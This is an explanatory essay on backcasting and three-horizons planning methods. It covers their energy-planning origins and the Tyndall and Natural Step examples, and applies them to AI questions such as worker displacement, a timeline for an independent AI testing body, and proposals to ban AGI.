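# Backcasting and three horizons methods for planning toward desired AI futures

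## What are backcasting and three horizons, and why use them for AI?

Backcasting is a planning method in which people describe a future they want, then work back to the present to identify the steps that would have to come before it. Three horizons is a way of mapping change. Its users compare the system that dominates today with the one they hope will replace it, and sort the activity in between by which of the two it helps. Energy analysts, environmental researchers and business planners developed these methods, mostly for changes that take decades. Planners now apply them to advanced AI, which may change society within a few years.

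### One question, three kinds of study

Take a single question: what becomes of office workers if AI can do much of their work by 2030?

Forecasters look for the most likely outcome. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs projects that AI could displace that share of workers. Briggs finds that companies have tended to delay automation layoffs until a downturn, so much of the job loss may not come until the next recession. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* offers a milder forecast, that AI will absorb many of the tasks that make up a job but may leave the job itself in place. The two forecasts disagree about what will happen, and events will eventually show which is more accurate.

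An exploratory scenario planner does not have to choose between possible futures. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. A labour ministry could check whether its unemployment insurance scheme would hold up in each case.

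A backcaster begins by choosing an end state, for example that in 2032 nobody whose job AI has replaced has lost more than a tenth of their income for longer than a year. For that to be true, someone must already be paying displaced workers in 2031. The payments need either an agency that can tell jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to other causes, or a rule that makes the distinction unnecessary. Either way, there has to be a law and a source of money. A payroll tax is the obvious candidate, but in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so the tax would draw on a shrinking share of the economy just as claims rose. If Briggs is right about when companies lay people off, the law also has to be in force before the next recession, which nobody can date. The backcaster has now learned what somebody would have to do to reach her end state,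 and roughly in what order, but not how likely it is.

Futures researchers call these three kinds of study predictive, exploratory and normative. The division in common use comes from Börjeson and colleagues (2006), in *Scenario types and techniques*, who sorted studies by what the user needs to know:

| Kind of study | Question | Typical product |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | What will happen? | A forecast, with likelihoods |
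| Exploratory | What can happen? | A set of widely different scenarios |
| Normative | How can a specific target be reached? | A pathway to a goal |

The table sorts scenarios by the question they address, not by their content, so the same picture of 2030 could appear in all three rows. One analyst might forecast an economy in which AI does half of all cognitive work, another might use it as a stress test, and a third might treat it as a goal. Calling a scenario "normative" doesn't mean that the researchers approve of the goal. As Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) explain in *Consolidating backcasting*, the older label for this category was "preferable" futures, which does require a judgement that the goal is good. Börjeson and colleagues asked only how to reach it.

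They also divide normative studies by whether the target can be reached within the main existing structures of society or requires breaking them. Backcasting is for targets that require breaking them. In the version that Mattias Höjer and his co-workers developed in Sweden, the analysts check whether the goal looks reachable without structural change before they go further. If it does, ordinary planning is enough.

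### Origins in energy planning

Backcasting began in the 1970s as a criticism of energy forecasting. Forecasters usually extended past trends, predicted rapidly rising consumption, and looked to large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants to supply it. In 1976, the American energy analyst Amory Lovins responded with an article called "Energy Strategy: The Road Not Taken". According to Quist's (2007) thesis, *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Lovins assumed that future demand depends mainly on present policy, so it made more sense to describe a desirable energy future first and then work back to the policies that would steer the industry there. Lovins called this "backwards-looking analysis". His "soft path" combined efficient use of energy with a shift to renewable supply, and he argued that a country could not follow it and the "hard" path of ever more large plants at the same time.

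The article met fierce resistance. *Soft vs hard energy paths*, a collection of ten critical essays, includes one titled "The Road Not Taken--and Wisely So". However, RMI, the institute Lovins co-founded, calculated around 2012 that the United States was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of energy productivity, close to the soft-path graph in the original article. But the country continued to rely on fossil fuels, so roughly half of the future Lovins wanted arrived. The match on efficiency also does not show that the country got there by following his path.

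The name came from John Robinson, a Canadian researcher who proposed "energy backcasting" in 1982. He credited Lovins with the idea and turned it into a six-step procedure. Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict*, then offered a general method for changes 20 to 100 years ahead, with environment and development problems in mind. He distinguished backcasting by its concern with "how desirable futures can be attained" (quoted in Damsø, Christensen and Kjær, 2014, *Back to the Future*). He meant it to compare the feasibility of different futures and their social, environmental and political consequences, not to produce blueprints. Robinson also pointed out that the procedure works for a future people want to avoid, which matters for AI because people may agree on a disaster more readily than on a utopia.

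Planning from a goal predates the work of Lovins and Robinson. Erich Jantsch described "normative forecasting" in 1967, and the Apollo space programme is a standard example. Lovins and Robinson added the idea of using a goal to challenge an official projection.

Around 1990, backcasting researchers shifted their focus from energy to sustainability in general, including water, transport, food and households. Some also began to involve stakeholders in building visions and pathways, an approach called participatory backcasting. The Dutch government's Sustainable Technology Development programme did this from 1993 to 2001, and researchers in Sweden and Canada made similar changes. Advocates hoped that people who had helped to build a vision would feel committed to it and act on it. The literature has grown steadily since, and Kishita and colleagues counted 753 papers on backcasting between 1973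 and 2022.

### The complaint against forecasts

Backcasting's founders objected that a forecast could help bring about the trend it projects. Suppose an energy ministry expects demand to double and approves power stations to match. Once the stations exist, their owners need customers, and the government has little reason to pay for insulation. Demand then rises, and the forecast looks accurate partly because officials acted on it.

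Damsø and colleagues, for example, planned a switch to fully renewable, locally produced energy by 2050 for the Danish Region of Zealand. The region used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008. Without intervention, demand would reach 187 petajoules by 2050, but local renewable resources could supply only 129. Savings and efficiency measures could bring demand down to 75 petajoules, which those resources could easily cover. A planner who took the projection as given would conclude that the region could not supply itself, while one who starts from the goal has a reason to look for those measures, because demand is now one of the things to change.

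Quist attributes a subtler version of the complaint to the Swedish researcher K. H. Dreborg. Forecasters work from dominant trends, so they are unlikely to propose solutions that break those trends, and over time people's sense of what is reasonable narrows to match them. As an alternative, Saglietti, Holmén and Holmberg (2026), in *Walking together by asking questions*, would ask what is desirable before asking what is feasible, because the future depends partly on what people decide to pursue as well as on what is likely.

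Planners who use backcasting still need forecasts. The Zealand planners could see the gap between 187 and 129 petajoules only because they had made a projection. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews past long-term energy forecasts for the United States and still explains why such forecasts are useful. Höjer and Mattsson treat the two approaches as complements, where planners forecast first, compare the result with the goal, and backcast if the trend is heading somewhere else. A forecast can also change the outcome, since a prediction of mass layoffs may frighten a legislature into preventing them. According to Quist, forecasts are reliable over short periods in well-defined, fairly stable systems. The labour market under advanced AI may be neither well defined nor stable.

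### Three horizons

Backcasting puts steps in order, but it can leave open who gains from each step and who might use it for other purposes. Three horizons is a method for mapping that. The first horizon (H1) is the established pattern. In the example of the office workers, it is a society in which most people's income and security depend on holding a job. The third (H3) is the hoped-for successor, such as a society in which losing a job to AI no longer threatens anyone's livelihood. The second (H2) is the transitional activity between them, which takes two forms. An H2+ innovation helps the successor emerge, as a city's wage insurance pilot would if legislators later made it a national entitlement. An H2- innovation ends up sustaining the established pattern. An example is a retraining subsidy that large employers spend on courses they would have paid for anyway. Practitioners call this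 capture, the absorption of an innovation by the system it was meant to replace. The two forms can look identical at the start, so anyone using the method has to ask what would lead a given innovation to become one or the other.

### Why AI, and why now

Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy grows 15 percent a year, which would double its size in about five years.

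As of December 2026, AI has not yet changed society that much, but it already does skilled work, often quickly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US adults and staff at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 percent say a task well suited to AI now takes them a quarter of the time or less, compared with 59 percent of Anthropic staff. Most people in both groups expect rapid progress, but they disagree about how much of their own work AI will be able to do. Over half of the staff think AI will be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, while only 5 percent of US workers think the same of theirs. Future models may also be able to build their own successors, which could speed up progress further.

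This spread of expectations is one reason to plan from a goal. A plan based on a single forecast fails if the forecast is wrong, while "no displaced worker falls into poverty" remains a sensible aim whether displacement comes in 2028 or 2038. This argument is limited, because the pace of AI also affects which goals are attainable and what they cost. Another reason is that laws, agencies and tax systems take years to set up. More than 200 economists made this case in a joint call for workforce policies in July 2026: "We cannot improvise our strategy and institutions in the middle of the transformation" (reported in Human Resources Director, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*).

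AI is mostly the kind of problem backcasting was made for. Dreborg recommended the method for complex and persistent problems in which major change is necessary, dominant trends are part of the problem, and markets leave some people to bear costs that others create. Advanced AI plausibly meets all of those conditions. But Dreborg also wanted a time horizon long enough for radical alternatives to develop, and AI fits that condition poorly. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, contrasted backcasting with decision analysis, a set of techniques for choosing among defined options. They described typical backcasting problems as broad, poorly defined and more than 30 years long, and typical decision-analysis problems as narrow, well defined and less than five years long. The question about office workers is as broad as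 any in the backcasting literature, but its time horizon is only about four years.

Wilson and colleagues also found that backcasting is often only weakly linked to current policy-making. Researchers have written much more about visions than about how to get from a vision to something a government could do next. A group can spend two days describing 2040 without identifying anything to act on.

Either method, when used on AI, should be judged by what it exposes that people would otherwise have missed. It might expose a missing intermediate step, such as setting up an agency to decide who lost a job to AI before anyone can pay compensation. It might also expose conflicts between goals or actors. For example, a payroll tax sets workers who need the money against employers who could pay less of it by automating more. Finally, it might expose decision points, where someone's choice opens or closes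 later options. "The legislature must pass wage insurance before the next recession" identifies a decision point, unlike "Society must prepare for automation," because it specifies who has to choose and what happens to the later options if they wait.

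## How does a backcast work, step by step?

Backcasting has no standard procedure. Kishita and colleagues found so much variety that they think readers can learn little about what researchers did from the label "backcasting study". Two versions cover much of the range. Robinson wrote one in 1990 for analysts working largely on their own. Jaco Quist and Philip Vergragt published the other in 2006 for analysts working with the companies, officials and citizens who would have to act on the results.

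### Robinson's procedure

Quist lists six steps in Robinson's procedure, and they fit most subjects:

1. Determine objectives. The analysts settle what the study is for and what it covers.
2. Specify goals, constraints and targets. They turn the desired future into conditions that the finished scenario has to meet, such as a ceiling on emissions.
3. Describe the present system. They record what it produces and consumes, including flows of materials, which gives them a baseline.
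4. Specify exogenous variables. They decide what to take as given, such as population growth or world prices.
5. Construct the scenario. They combine the targets, the baseline and the outside assumptions into a description of the end state and check that it is physically consistent, for example that energy supply matches demand.
6. Analyse the impacts. They work out the social, economic and environmental consequences and the policies the scenario would require.

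If the impacts are unacceptable or the numbers are inconsistent, the analysts rebuild the scenario. Robinson did not specify who should set the goals, and he did not make working backward a separate step. He used "backcasting" for the whole procedure, so the analysts have to work out the route back to the present at some point during it.

Hughes (2011), in *The methodological basis for low carbon scenarios*, points out that analysts who follow Robinson concentrate on whether the end state is technically feasible and work out the policy implications separately at the end. This became a common template for low-carbon studies. Working in this order can produce a scenario in which energy supply meets demand but nobody has a reason to build the power stations. Hughes sees more value in a chain of events that starts from the present. People can judge whether each event could plausibly follow from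 the one before, and can later compare the chain with real events to see which path they are on.

### A framework for working with stakeholders

Quist and Vergragt (2006), in *Past and future backcasting*, proposed a framework of five steps, broad enough to cover most participatory studies. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2007) give the main product of each step, which the last column of this table expands:

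| Step | What the participants start with | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic problem orientation | A problem, and any goals the sponsors have already fixed | An analysis of the present system and its stakeholders, with agreed goals |
| Develop a future vision | The analysis and the goals | One or more pictures of a future that meets the goals |
| Backcasting analysis | A vision | A list of what is necessary to reach it |
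| Elaborate the vision and define an agenda | The vision and the list | A more detailed, assessed scenario and an action agenda |
| Embed the results and stimulate follow-up | The agenda, and people willing to take it on | Research, policy or business projects that continue after the study |

Participants can move back and forth between the steps. They may also join after the goals have been set. In the Dutch Sustainable Technology Development programme, senior people in ministries and some leading companies approved a 40-year horizon and a twentyfold gain in environmental efficiency before the individual studies began. Participants could then discuss how to feed a country while meeting those goals, but not the goals themselves.

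Each step of the framework generally draws on methods for running workshops, designing visions, analysing them and managing the project. The framework's users also set separate demands for the values the future must satisfy, how the process should run and the quality of the knowledge it produces.

Published accounts of backcasting give much less detail on the backward step, which gives the method its name. Quist, who also studied the outcomes of three Dutch backcasting projects, compared four approaches, including Robinson's. Two had no separate backward step. The other two had one but were described without specifying methods or tools for it, and Quist concluded that the step was "underdeveloped in methodological terms". In one of those two, a European project on sustainable households, the researchers expected to do all the backcasting in a single workshop, but it ended up spread over much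 of the project.

Quist's later version includes a "what-how-who" analysis, in which participants ask what has to change, how it could change and who would have to act. Kishita's method uses logic trees, diagrams that break a goal into its parts. Both aids help a group list what is needed, but neither shows by itself whether the list is complete or how long each item will take. Many studies also give less attention to the path than to the future it leads to. Of the five projects Kishita and colleagues use as illustrations, they classify four as mainly about what the future looks like and only one as mainly about how to get there.

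Backcasting takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to check first whether the problem meets Dreborg's conditions. Britain's energy system in the early 2000s plausibly met all of them, including the long time horizon that AI lacks. The government wanted a deep cut in carbon emissions over about half a century, while air travel was growing fast and passengers did not pay for all the damage their flights caused.

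### The Tyndall scenarios

The Tyndall Centre, a British partnership of climate researchers, carried out one of the more fully documented backcasts on this problem. The target was a 60 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, which a royal commission had proposed in 2000 and the government had adopted. The official calculations left out international aviation and shipping, so the Tyndall team added them. With these included, meeting the target meant cutting emissions from about 165 million tonnes of carbon a year in 2002 to about 65 million in 2050 (Mander, Bows and colleagues, 2008, *The Tyndall decarbonisation scenarios—Part I*).

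The team did not try to predict how much energy Britain would use. They chose four levels of consumption for 2050, at 90, 130, 200 and 330 million tonnes of oil equivalent a year, when the country was using about 170. In a spreadsheet they divided demand into 15 sectors and gave each an average annual rate of change, g, compounded over 48 years:

energy in 2050 = energy in 2002 × (1 + g)^48

For the economy as a whole, the lowest level implies that energy use falls by about 1.3 percent a year, and the highest implies that it rises by about 1.4 percent a year. This difference of less than three percentage points a year leads to futures that differ almost fourfold in energy use.

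They then matched fuels and technologies to the demand and adjusted them until the emissions fitted the limit. Emissions equal the energy used multiplied by the carbon released per unit of energy, so higher demand requires a cleaner supply. If demand is 90 million tonnes, carbon per unit of energy has to fall by about a quarter from its 2002 level, compared with about four-fifths if demand is 330 million.

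The team drafted eight end states, two for each level of consumption. Twenty invited experts criticised them at a one-day workshop, and the team kept four, one for each level. It gave the scenarios neutral names, from Red for the lowest consumption to Purple for the highest. The published set also includes a fifth scenario, Pink, which is another high-energy future.

In a second workshop, twenty people, mostly from organisations that carry out energy policy, worked backward from the end states. They started with "critical factors", the changes that would have to be in place by 2015 and by 2030 for a given end state. Policies did not count as critical factors. Participants next worked out what each factor would require in technology, behaviour and industry, and only then looked for policies that could bring those changes about. For Purple, one critical factor was a large expansion of nuclear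 power, which required new reactor technology, sites, regulation and licensing.

One day was not long enough to work out pathways for every factor, so participants covered only those they considered most important, and the researchers wrote the rest. At a third workshop, participants were supposed to score the scenarios' consequences, but many wanted to argue about the scenarios instead. No participant attended all three workshops, so the research team supplied much of the reasoning that connected the end states to the present.

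Anderson, Mander and Larkin (2005), in *Decarbonising the UK*, found that aviation used between one third and two thirds of the country's carbon allowance in every scenario except Red. This exposed a conflict in government policy, because one policy paper called for deep carbon cuts while another supported considerable growth in flying. High-energy futures required immediate action on both supply and demand, because work had to start on research and site evaluations for large infrastructure, whereas low-energy futures required immediate action on demand only.

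These findings came from different parts of the method. Adding up the emissions in the end state reveals the aviation conflict before any working backward. The need to start early on supply comes from the path to that end state, because it depends on how long infrastructure takes to plan and build.

### Necessary for what?

Working backward produces statements of the form "for this to happen, that has to happen first". Each one applies to a particular pathway. In the Blue scenario, participants planned to run transport on hydrogen made from coal. In Turquoise, they expected nuclear plants to supply hydrogen as well as electricity. A coal gasification industry was therefore necessary for the Blue pathway but not for a 60 percent cut in emissions.

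A backcast along one pathway to a goal supports the claim that anyone who follows that pathway must take a given step. To show that the step is necessary for the goal itself, the analyst would have to find it on every pathway to that goal, including those nobody has thought of.

Planners can get closer by drawing up several very different pathways and looking for the steps they share. The Tyndall scenarios share early action on energy demand, but not early action on supply. They also all still included coal in 2050. *Decarbonising the UK Revisited* (Gharde, Larkin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with more than 80 other scenarios from 2002 to 2009 and found none that did without coal by 2022. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024, which shows that what dozens of scenarios have in common may be an assumption their makers shared. The closure does not prove that a route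 without coal reaches the target, because the target year is still a long way off.

The record for households is similar. Gharde and colleagues drew a straight line from each scenario's starting year to 2050 and read off the values for 2022. By then, electricity supplied at least 55 percent of household energy in every Tyndall scenario, but the actual figure was 24 percent, barely up from 22 percent in 2002. A straight line is a crude test, since a pathway could leave most of its electrification until late. Yet even without this shift to electricity, one of the main changes in the scenarios, total energy demand, adjusted for aviation and shipping, fell from 147 to 116 million tonnes of oil equivalent. Only the Red scenario came close to so low a figure. Efficiency played a key part in the fall, but so did slower economic growth, the movement of some manufacturing abroad and the pandemic.

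A list of necessary steps may also not be enough to reach the goal. Purple's nuclear expansion could have had its sites, licences and reactor designs and still failed because no investor wanted to pay for it. To find such a gap, a backcaster has to ask at each stage whether the steps so far would produce the next one.

### An illustrative AI example

Suppose the goal is that, by the end of 2035, an independent body can stop the release of an unsafe AI model. The durations below are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of how long governments would take.

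Other states would have to recognise the body's decisions, since developers could otherwise release the model from another country. Recognition takes two years, so it has to begin by the end of 2033. Other governments will want to see the body at work before they defer to it, so by then it must have completed a first binding round of tests, which takes one year. The body needs trained staff to begin that round at the end of 2032. Staffing takes two years and cannot start until a law gives the body powers and a budget. Passing that law takes three years.

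Someone must also validate the tests by checking that they can distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. This takes three years but requires no new law, so it can happen alongside the legislation and staffing.

| Step | Years | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 3 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 | None |
| Staffing | 2 | End of 2030 | End of 2032 | None |
| Validating tests | 3 | End of 2029 | End of 2032 | 2 years |
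| First binding round of tests | 1 | End of 2032 | End of 2033 | None |
| Recognition by other states | 2 | End of 2033 | End of 2035 | None |

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path, because it determines the shortest time the project can take. Here it is 3 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 8 years, so work on the legislation must begin by the end of 2027. As of December 2026, that leaves one year. If the law takes a year longer than planned, the goal slips to 2036. Validation takes three years and can run during the five years of legislation and staffing, so it has two years of slack and can begin as late as the end of 2029 without delaying anything else.

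The dates show that validation has to begin a year before the law passes and three years before the body is fully staffed, which a simple list of steps would hide. The body therefore cannot validate its own tests. Somebody else has to do the work, and pay for it, before anyone knows whether the law will pass. AI developers are obvious candidates because they have the models and the engineers, but they would be shaping tests that the body will later use on them.

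PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* presents backcasting as a way to identify strategic choices and windows of opportunity. The chain contains several:

- By the end of 2027, a government has to decide whether to start on a bill.
- By the end of 2029, a funder has to commit money to validation.
- Before the law passes, legislators have to decide whether to write particular tests into it. Doing so would tell developers what to expect, but might fix in law tests that nobody has finished validating.
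- During 2033, the body may have to decide whether to block a model. A block could cost the developer a great deal of money, and the government may not want to see a domestic company fall behind foreign rivals. But if the body lets through a model that failed its tests, other states will have little reason to recognise its decisions.

The body would also face a conflict over staffing, because many of the people best able to test advanced models work for the companies that make them. It would have to either hire them, at some risk to its independence, or train others, which would take longer.

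Building the chain also forces the backcaster to clarify an ambiguity that was already in the goal. If stopping a release within one country is enough, recognition by other states is no longer a required step, and the latest start moves two years later, to the end of 2029.

None of these steps is needed on every pathway to the goal. For example, a government might give the power to an existing regulator that already has suitable staff. Removing the staffing step would shorten the critical path to six years, and legislation could again wait until the end of 2029. But validation and legislation would then take the same three years, leaving validation with no slack, so a planner who shortens one step has to recalculate the rest.

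The table also doesn't show how likely the plan is to succeed. Suppose each of the four steps on the critical path has an 80 percent chance of finishing on time, independently of the others, and nobody can make up a delay. The chance that all four finish on time is then 0.8^4, or about 41 percent. Even if they do, the tests may miss the danger, or a developer may use an unsafe model internally without ever releasing it. Tests validated on 2030 models may not work on 2035 models. If the deadline were earlier, the latest start date could already have passed.

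Finally, the chain leaves out what other people will do in the meantime, because a backcaster who asks only what success requires has no reason to include it. Hughes describes a different approach in the Mont Fleur scenarios, in which South African politicians, activists, academics and business people considered how their country might change between 1992 and 2002 by working forward from decisions the main actors might take. Three of their four stories ended badly, and Hughes considers those as informative as the successful one. The same exercise for the testing body would have to include a developer that opposes the body and has years to act. That developer could lobby against the bill, hire the experts the body needs, or release its systems earlier to avoid the first binding tests.

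## Should the starting point be a picture of the future or a set of principles?

How a backcaster words the goal can change the rest of the plan. In the example of the testing body, dropping recognition by other states from the goal moved the latest start by two years. The Tyndall team described its goals in detail, down to the fuels Britain would use in 2050. In *Backcasting* (2000), the Swedish researchers John Holmberg and Karl-Henrik Robèrt, an oncologist, proposed that planners describe much less and start from a short set of conditions that any acceptable future must meet. This approach is called backcasting from principles.

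### The case against detailed pictures

The Alliance for Strategic Sustainable Development's *Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development (FSSD\*)*, a summary of the method that grew out of this work, lists four problems with planning toward a scenario. Large groups struggle to agree on the details of a distant future. Technology and culture change, so committing early to specific assumptions about them may be unwise. It is also hard to know whether a picture of the future is sustainable and to compare plans based on different pictures.

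The Tyndall scenarios, which still include coal in 2050, show how quickly a picture of the future can become outdated. A government that had adopted the Blue scenario as its goal would still have been planning a coal gasification industry after Britain's last coal-fired power station had closed. If it had adopted only the emissions limit, it could have dropped coal without changing its goal.

However, these problems are less serious for a planner who uses several pictures of the future instead of one. The Tyndall team kept four end states, so nobody had to agree on a single one. All four had to meet the same emissions limit, which made them easier to compare. Because that limit was a condition rather than a picture, the team was already combining the two approaches.

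The framework's developers compare planning to chess. A player who decides in the opening where every piece will stand at the end will play badly. She should aim for checkmate, which many positions satisfy. The comparison makes the method look easier than it is, because the rules of chess define checkmate completely and both players can see when it has happened. No such rules define a sustainable society, so planners have to write the definition themselves.

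### The Natural Step's conditions

Robèrt founded The Natural Step, a non-profit organisation that promotes such a definition to companies and towns. He and his co-workers did not begin by imagining a good society. They asked by what basic mechanisms people damage nature and society, looking for causes early in the chain and not for the many harms that follow. Then they put a "not" in front of each mechanism. Robèrt, Broman and Basile (2013), in *Analyzing the Concept of Planetary Boundaries from a Strategic Sustainability Perspective*, give the result as four conditions. In a sustainable society, nature is not subject to systematic increases in:

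1. concentrations of substances from the Earth's crust, such as fossil carbon and metals;
2. concentrations of substances that society produces, such as the refrigerants known as CFCs;
3. physical degradation, such as large-scale forest clearance and overfishing.

The remaining condition is social:

4. Society does not systematically make it harder for people to meet their own needs, for example through abuse of political or economic power.

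The word "systematically" separates a single accident from a practice that adds to the damage year after year.

The framework also sets five tests for any such list. Each condition must be *necessary* for the goal, so that planners don't restrict themselves needlessly, and together the conditions must be *sufficient* to cover all of it. They must be *general* enough to make sense to everyone involved and *concrete* enough to guide a decision. They must also be distinct, or *non-overlapping* in Holmberg and Robèrt's term, so that people can understand each one separately and develop an indicator for it.

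A good condition has to apply to the whole planet and still be concrete enough to guide a single organisation, which is difficult because making a condition more general tends to make it less concrete. *Operative System for Strategic Sustainable Development* (Broman and Robèrt, 2025), written by the framework's developers, complains that most sustainability tools cannot connect these two scales, so they give a company little guidance on how to contribute.

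### From conditions to actions

Holmberg described a four-step procedure for companies in 1998, and practitioners now know its successor as ABCD. In the version that Robèrt and colleagues describe, participants take these steps:

- **A:** They discuss what they are planning and agree on a vision of success that satisfies the conditions.
- **B:** They examine the present, listing where current practice violates the conditions and what they have to work with.
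- **C:** They brainstorm solutions and check them only against the vision, setting aside for the moment what they can afford or what equipment they already own.
- **D:** They rank the solutions and decide what to do first.

The last two steps come in this order because a group that considers cost too early will drop options that it cannot afford this year but could reach in stages.

Participants rank the options by asking whether each step moves in the right direction and fast enough, whether it is a flexible platform that later steps can build on, and whether it will bring an adequate return soon enough to pay for what comes next.

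Electrolux, the appliance manufacturer, used the framework when it had to replace the CFCs in its refrigerators because they damage the ozone layer. The usual substitute was HCFCs, a related group of chemicals that do less damage. A planner who looked only at ozone would have approved them, but HCFCs also break down slowly in nature, which conflicts with the framework's condition on substances that society produces. A company that switched to them would later have had to pay for a second switch, to hydrocarbons. HCFCs were therefore a step in the right direction but a poor platform for further steps. Electrolux decided to move away from all persistent refrigerants not found in nature, and according to Robèrt and colleagues it could make that choice without detailed calculations.

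This example is the best argument for the framework, because the condition exposed a dead end that a narrower target would have hidden. But it comes from the framework's developers, who had an incentive to pick a case that went well.

### Do principles motivate people?

A picture of a town with clean air and cheap heating is easier to understand and more motivating than a principle such as "no systematic increase in concentrations". The Natural Step's *The Four System Conditions of a Sustainable Society* acknowledges that the scientific wording can confuse people who try to use it, and offers a simpler version.

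The Natural Step's practitioners have responded by adding a picture of the future back in. Leung, in *Backcasting*, explains an ABCD procedure, which stands for awareness, baseline, compelling vision and "down to action". The vision is meant to create a tension between the present and the future that moves people to act. Leung describes using the procedure with the Energy Futures Lab, a Canadian programme, where the organisers struggled to combine 40 people's ideas into statements that did not feel "watered down, generic and confusing". A group that tries to write an inspiring picture together may therefore end up with something as bland as a principle. Saglietti and colleagues try another remedy, combining backcasting with prefiguration, in which people practise now, on a small scale, the arrangements they hope to see later.

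Another, more practical weakness of principles is that they don't give a planner enough detail to work out a schedule. The planner of the testing body found her latest start date by adding up how long each step would take, but a principle such as "People must not lose the ability to control AI" doesn't include any steps to add up. To find missing steps and decision points, she must at some point describe particular institutions, and the Alliance accepts that backcasting from principles may include scenarios. It is sensible to use principles to reject bad end states and dead-end steps, and pictures of the future to work out the schedule.

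### Where the disagreements go

People who agree on a principle can still disagree about how to apply it. Suppose a town council has adopted all four conditions and wants to replace petrol cars with electric ones. That would reduce the use of fossil carbon but require more mined metal, and the same condition covers both. Under the framework, the council would judge a compromise by whether it serves as a platform for eventually meeting every condition. A new mine might pass if manufacturers will recycle the metal indefinitely. But the councillors still have to decide how long to wait for the recycling, and what to tell the people who live next to the mine.

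Upham (2000), in *Scientific consensus on sustainability*, doubts that the agreement was as deep as it looked. The Natural Step says that an international network of scientists reached its conclusions about environmental damage unanimously. Upham finds the appearance of consensus unjustified because other sustainability principles differ widely in their purposes and implications. He also finds The Natural Step ambiguous about how to assess risk. Its conditions imply no growth in the physical size of the economy, apart from biodegradable material, and it is unlikely that every company that adopted them meant to commit to this. He explains their popularity using the idea of a "boundary object", which different groups can share because each can interpret it in its own way.

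One reply to Upham is that a shared vocabulary is useful even when people disagree, because it helps them find where they disagree. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying there is a scientific consensus. Upham also argues that defining sustainability requires choosing which features of the world to sustain, and that science cannot make that choice alone. This point is harder to answer.

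### Are the conditions sufficient?

One gap in the condition is that it allows a pollutant to level off at a harmful concentration. Suppose a factory releases 10 tonnes of a pollutant a year and nature breaks down 5 percent of whatever is present. The pollutant builds up to 200 tonnes and stays there, because nature then breaks down 10 tonnes a year, as much as the factory releases. The factory now meets the condition because the concentration is no longer increasing, even if 200 tonnes is enough to kill the fish.

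Robèrt and colleagues compare their conditions to the rule that people avoid obesity by not systematically eating more energy than they use. This analogy has the same gap, because someone who is already obese can follow the rule exactly and stay obese.

Their partial answer is to combine the conditions with planetary boundaries, which are measured limits for the Earth as a whole that would serve as a warning system. When they wrote, scientists had proposed nine boundaries and had numbers for seven. They think relying on limits alone would also be a mistake, because companies might wait for better data or bargain over who gets the largest share of the permitted pollution. A planner who knows the mechanism can act before anyone has measured the limit. This is a good argument for using both, but it also means the conditions alone are not enough to keep people safe.

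The social condition has fared worse. Missimer, Robèrt and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the possibility of a systematic and generic approach to social sustainability*, found that it lacked robustness. Missimer, Robèrt and Broman (2017) replaced it in *A strategic approach to social sustainability*. They first identified what a society needs to preserve, such as trust and the capacity to learn, and asked how those things break down. From this they derived five new conditions, which they call a hypothesis: people should face no structural obstacles to health, influence, competence, impartiality or meaning-making. Missimer's thesis, *Social Sustainability within the Framework for Strategic Sustainable Development*, reports two evaluations, one of which used workshops and interviews with practitioners. Both suggest that the new conditions are useful and workable, but they could not establish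 that five are enough, since users can find a list helpful without noticing what is missing from it.

### A line for AI developers

Two writers on AI have proposed conditions instead of a finished society, although neither presents them as a backcast. One is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. He wants governments to stop anyone from building it. Companies could still build "Tool AI", which may be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three properties.

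Aguirre argues that the ban is necessary for people to stay in control, because nobody can control something they can neither understand nor predict. A critic who expects researchers to solve that problem would call the ban unnecessary. Aguirre partly allows for this, because he accepts that humanity may eventually choose to build more independent systems, once it has the science and institutions to do so safely. The ban is therefore a condition for the transition but not for every acceptable future.

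The ban is not *sufficient*, even on his own account. He expects Tool AI to be highly disruptive and wants new ways to distribute its benefits so that a few companies do not end up with most of the power. The ban alone would not do this. It does well as a *general* principle, since a legislator, a chip manufacturer and a voter can all understand it, although many of the companies it would bind have made AGI their stated goal.

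Aguirre makes the ban concrete by proposing hard caps on the computation that developers may use to train and run AI. Regulators could enforce a cap because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. But computation is only a stand-in for the three properties, and as methods improve, developers can get more capability from the same amount of it, so a fixed cap would gradually let through more dangerous systems. The properties are also matters of degree, and they partly overlap. For example, Aguirre counts long-range planning as part of autonomy, but it is also plausibly a form of intelligence. The overlap matters less than the lack of an agreed point at which each property becomes "high", because a system has to have all three to cross the line.

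### Conditions for a society that can choose later

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes the broader aim of reaching "viatopia", a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible. MacAskill expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to later generations, but he also thinks that solving problems one at a time will not be enough when superintelligence brings many at once. Society could aim for viatopia without yet knowing what the best future looks like, just as a teenager can see the value of a good education without knowing what career she wants.

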